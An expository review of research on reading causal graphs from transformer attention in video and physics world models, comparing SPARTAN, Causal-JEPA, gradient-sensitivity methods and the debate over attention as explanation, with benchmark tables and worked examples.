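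This is the hoped-for pattern, but it comes from one moment in one layer. The model predicted 89.6% of colour changes correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, so it must usually have used the colour of the last ball touched. But that information could have travelled indirectly. Attention could have copied the other ball's colour into a ball's token at the moment of contact, and from there into the same ball's later tokens. The attention map for the colour change would then show the ball attending only to itself.

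The wall is also missing from the map, because the model has tokens only for balls. Hitting the wall triggers the change, but no attention weight could represent an arrow from it.

### Building a graph from several layers

Researchers combine the attention maps from all layers to include indirect routes. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) describes an early version, which multiplies the layers' attention masks together to estimate a local causal graph, one that shows only what affects what at a given moment. Such a graph has an arrow between two billiard balls just before they collide, but not when they are at opposite ends of the table. A single graph for all moments would connect every pair of balls that could ever collide. The method uses local graphs to create training data. If two parts of a scene don't affect each other, it can swap one of them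 with the same part of another recording.

Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025), in *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, build the graph layer by layer. For each layer they compute a table A, in which the entry for tokens i and j is close to 1 if i reads from j and close to 0 if it doesn't. They add the identity matrix I, because each token also keeps its own vector through the residual stream. Then they multiply the tables for all L layers:

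Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

If the entries of each layer's attention matrix are exactly 0 or 1, each entry of Ā is the number of paths from one token to another. With two layers, the product is I + A¹ + A² + A²A¹. Suppose a spoon token attends to a hand token in layer 1, and a ball token attends to the spoon token in layer 2. The term A²A¹ then contains one path from the hand to the ball. If the two steps are reversed, there is no path, because the ball token attends to the spoon token before the spoon token has received information from the hand.

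### Why good prediction does not fix the graph

Petri and colleagues took this formula from Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, who argue that ordinary attention is an unreliable basis for a graph. Applied to a cup that only a hand can move, their argument has four steps:

1. To predict the cup perfectly, the model needs information from the hand, so its attention weight on the hand has to be above zero.
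2. Nothing requires this weight to be the largest.
3. Nothing discourages the model from also attending to irrelevant objects, as long as they don't spoil the prediction.
4. A threshold that turns weights into arrows may therefore miss the hand and include something irrelevant.

Suppose the cup will move the same distance h as the hand. A head gives the hand a weight of 0.2 and the table 0.8. The hand's value is 5h and the table's is 0, so the output is 0.2 × 5h + 0.8 × 0 = h. The prediction is correct, but a graph that keeps only weights above 0.5 has an arrow to the cup from the table and none from the hand. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors would correct this example. It wouldn't help if the head took in a large contribution from the table and the next MLP discarded it.

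SPARTAN, the model that Lei and colleagues propose, uses hard attention, in which each connection is either open or closed. A closed connection passes on nothing. The model opens the connection from token j to token i with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the smallest expected number of paths that keeps the prediction error at or below that of a fully connected model. For the cup, the options are:

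| Open connections to the cup | Prediction error | Number of connections |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | 0 |
| Table | High | 1 |
| Hand | Low | 1 |
| Hand and table | Low | 2 |

The hand alone is the cheapest option with a low error.

Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer. For the ordinary transformer, they drew an arrow in the graph wherever an attention weight was above a threshold. They tested both models on a version of the video game Pong, a physics simulation called CREATE with balls, ladders and cannons, and recordings of real traffic. They measured each graph's error by its structural Hamming distance, which is the number of arrows that differ from the correct graph.

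| | Graph error, SPARTAN | Graph error, ordinary transformer | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Prediction error, ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 8.60 | 8.83 |
| CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 246.6 | 265.5 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The prediction errors differ by less than 8% in every row, but in the two simulations the ordinary transformer's graph has four to five times as many mistakes. The comparison favours the ordinary transformer, because Lei and colleagues used the correct graphs to choose its threshold, which would be impossible for a video whose graph is unknown. The traffic result is less informative because its "correct" graphs are people's subjective judgements of which vehicles matter to the driver.

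When Lei and colleagues removed objects that don't affect the one being predicted, the ordinary transformer's error changed by 1,140% on average in Pong and 138% in CREATE. Part of this change may be due to the scene being unfamiliar, because the Pong videos always contain the same four objects, but it suggests that the model had come to depend on irrelevant objects. One of its false arrows in Pong, from the score to the ball, may therefore correctly show what the model uses to predict the ball, even though the score doesn't affect the ball in the game.

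Petri and colleagues repeated the Pong test. Their own model, which uses attention only for interactions between objects and a different mechanism for each object's own motion, had a graph error of 1.41. Their re-implementation of SPARTAN's transformer scored 11.15, far from the published 1.51. The original code was not public, and they suspect that differences in implementation explain the gap. Without the penalty on paths, both models connected nearly everything to everything, with graph errors of 16.40 and 16.81. The penalty barely changed the transformer's prediction error. Sparsity helped in both studies, but how close it brings a transformer to the correct graph seems to depend on details of the training.

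A sparsity penalty also can't distinguish a cause from something that always moves with it. If a sleeve moves exactly as the hand does, an arrow from the sleeve predicts the cup's motion equally well and incurs the same penalty. The penalty can even favour the wrong graph. When two hands lift a box and a single shadow reveals the movements of both, one arrow from the shadow incurs a smaller penalty than two from the hands. Lei and colleagues trained on simulations with altered gravity, friction and other rules, which give a model more evidence about causes than ordinary footage does. They don't claim to have shown when the correct local graph can be recovered.

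### Hiding whole objects

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) changes the training task and leaves the attention mechanism as it is. A frozen encoder gives each object in each frame a vector, called a slot. During training, the researchers hide the recent history of some objects, keeping only each one's earliest vector to identify it. A predictor then has to fill in the hidden history and predict the future of all the objects. Because nearly all of a hidden cup's history is missing, the predictor can't interpolate between nearby frames of the cup and has to infer its motion from the other objects.

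The theoretical argument concerns what the researchers call the influence neighbourhood of a hidden object. This is a smallest set N of visible variables that is as informative about the object's state z as everything visible:

p(z | everything visible) = p(z | N)

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of z given everything visible, which equals its average given N. A model that does not use the information in N therefore makes larger errors than necessary. Attending to anything outside N does not reduce the error further, so an optimal model can concentrate its attention on N.

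The argument rests on four assumptions:

- An object's future depends on the past, without instantaneous effects between objects.
- The same rules apply in every video.
- Each slot represents one coherent object.
- The visible history is long enough to predict what comes next.

Even if all four hold, N need not consist of causes. If a hand is hidden and the cup it pushes is visible, the cup belongs in N because its path is good evidence of the hand's. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues don't assume that every common cause is visible, and they note that N may contain effects or variables that share a hidden cause with the object. By "causal" they mean predictive links from past to future that remain stable when objects are hidden. They explicitly do not claim causal identifiability, which would mean that the data and assumptions leave only one possible graph.

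The main test used CLEVRER, a collection of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different, for example if one object had been absent. The predictor extended each video, and a separate network learned to answer questions from the objects' paths. The rows below use the same encoder and hide up to four of seven slots, or the same share of individual vectors:

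| What training hides from the past | Correct counterfactual answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.68% |
| Whole objects | 68.81% |
| Randomly chosen vectors | 68.88% |
| Blocks of vectors that are adjacent in time | 69.81% |

Hiding whole objects raised accuracy by 21 points, but the other ways of hiding information did just as well, so the gain can't be credited to hiding whole objects, the feature on which the theoretical argument depends. Hiding whole objects did work better in a simulated pushing task, where hiding one of four slots succeeded in 88.7% of attempts, against 84.7% for random vectors and 55.3% for blocks. The benefit also depends on the encoder. With another encoder, SAVi, hiding up to two objects raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.10% to 60.19%, but hiding up to four lowered it to 34.06%.

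None of these scores measures whether attention follows the true influences. The researchers examined that separately in a few examples from PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles, and found that attention was more concentrated on the relevant objects than in a model trained without hiding. PHYRE provides no correct causal graphs, so they warn against treating the attention maps as recovered causal graphs.

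### An optimal solution exists, but training may not find it

The argument for Causal-JEPA shows that some optimal solutions concentrate attention on the influence neighbourhood, but not that training leads to one of them. In the example of the cup, a head with a weight of 1 on the hand and a hand value of h predicts perfectly, and so does the head with a weight of 0.2 on the hand, 0.8 elsewhere and a hand value of 5h. The training loss therefore doesn't favour the first, and which one emerges may depend on the random starting weights. SPARTAN's penalty favours the first, but Causal-JEPA has no such penalty. The Causal-JEPA paper argues that exposure to many different combinations of hidden objects favours stable links, which is plausible but not proven. Training may also stop before it reaches any optimum.

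*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) gives a guarantee about training in a much simpler setting, a single attention layer with several heads. It uses the layer's attention scores to estimate the graph that generated the data. The result assumes that no two causes of the same variable affect it in the same way, which would be false for two fingers that push a cup identically. Video transformers also have many more layers than the model studied.

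Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, avoid the problem by reading the graph from the model's sensitivity to its inputs. If f is the prediction for variable i, and x is the value of variable j some steps earlier, the strength of the arrow from j to i is

G = E[(∂f/∂x)²]

G is the average squared rate at which the prediction changes with the input. Both solutions for the cup give a sensitivity of 1 to the hand and 0 to the table, although their attention weights differ. Wang and colleagues prove that in an ideal model of data with constant Gaussian noise, G is above zero exactly where the true graph has an arrow. The proof requires that no hidden variable creates false links, causes act only on later time steps, the model's input extends far enough back, and effects don't cancel out exactly.

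In their experiments on simulated time series, they estimated these sensitivities with a related attribution method. Attention was a fairly good guide to the graph in one-layer transformers but of little use in deep ones. The sensitivities worked well in deep models as long as no important variables were hidden, but the method produced more false arrows as the number of hidden variables grew.

Another experiment tests whether a model improves when given a causal graph, which should make little difference if its attention already follows that graph. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, added a graph as a bias to the attention of TabPFN, a transformer that predicts from tables of data, without retraining it. On synthetic data whose distribution had shifted, this raised the model's score for telling two classes apart by 0.011, on a scale where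 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A random graph gave no gain. The improvement is small but statistically clear, and suggests that the model's own attention had not made full use of the causal structure.

### What breaks when tokens are patches

Most video transformers have tokens for image patches, not for objects such as the hand or the cup. A model can still predict well from patches. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of their model on a 4 × 4 grid of image cells, and it predicted 88.3% of the colour changes, nearly as many as the version with ball tokens. It did much worse, at 46.5% against 82.7%, when the new colour depended on the third most recent contact. Reading a causal graph from the grid version's attention is harder, because a cell can contain a ball at one moment and background at the next. The graph's arrows would therefore connect places rather than the objects that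 a causal claim is about.

A hand also covers many tokens, for example 128 if it covers 16 patches in each of eight time steps. A cup token that gives the hand 40% of its attention may then give each hand token only about 0.3%. A threshold of 1% would remove the hand from the graph but keep a single background token with 2%. Adding up the weights inside a hand mask solves this, but the graph then depends on where the mask ends.

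Counting paths through the layers doesn't work with ordinary attention. The softmax makes every weight positive, so in an encoder without a causal mask, each token is connected to every other token after one layer. With 2,048 tokens and 24 layers, there are more than 10⁷⁶ paths between any two tokens, even with one head per layer. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along the paths instead, but it leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs.

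The cup's tokens may already contain information about the hand, and a later head can then use it without any arrow from the hand in the graph. Lei and colleagues largely avoided this problem by cutting out each object with a mask and encoding it separately. Causal-JEPA's main encoder starts from features that DINOv2 computes from the whole image, so its slot for a cup may contain information about a nearby hand.

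Wang and colleagues need causes to come at least one time step before their effects, but a VideoMAE token covers two frames. When a hand is already pushing a cup, both move within the same two frames, so the order of the tokens can't show which is moving the other.

An unseen common cause can produce the same attention pattern as a push. Suppose someone outside the picture pulls a tablecloth on which a hand and a cup are resting. The hand's motion predicts the cup's, so it is useful for a model to attend from one to the other. An arrow from the hand to the cup would correctly show what the model uses but not what moves the cup, so a better way of reading the graph would not help.

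### The dispute over attention as explanation

Kadem and Zheng trace the wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's behavior back to language models. Early studies found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they referred to, and many researchers took these patterns as explanations of what a model did. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. That year, Serrano and Smith also found that removing the words with the most attention often changed the prediction little, and that removing words with little attention sometimes changed it a great deal.

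Wiegreffe and Pinter defended a more limited role for attention, also in 2019. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model does. An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. But even if another attention pattern would have given the same answer, the model may still have used the one it had. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg turned faithfulness into tests. Removing the parts that an explanation calls important should harm the output, and removing the parts it calls unimportant should not. These tests are less reliable when parts can replace one another.

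By 2026, the two sides had moved closer together. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that researchers need interventions to find out which patterns matter. Wang and colleagues are more sceptical and do not use raw attention as causal evidence. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues still use it, but only as a rough indication of which objects the predictor draws on.

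This dispute was about causes inside the model, but an arrow between a hand and a cup in a causal graph is a claim about causes in the scene.

Some researchers now build a causal graph into the attention mechanism itself. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses actions in games and robot tasks. The system estimates a "causality score" between 0 and 1 for each object, then multiplies its decision-making part's attention to that object by the score. If a cube and a lamp start with equal attention but score 0.9 and 0.1, the cube ends up with nine times as much attention as the lamp. Vakhitov and colleagues kept the name "causality score" from earlier work, but they note that the scores are learned measures of relevance, not independently identified causal effects.
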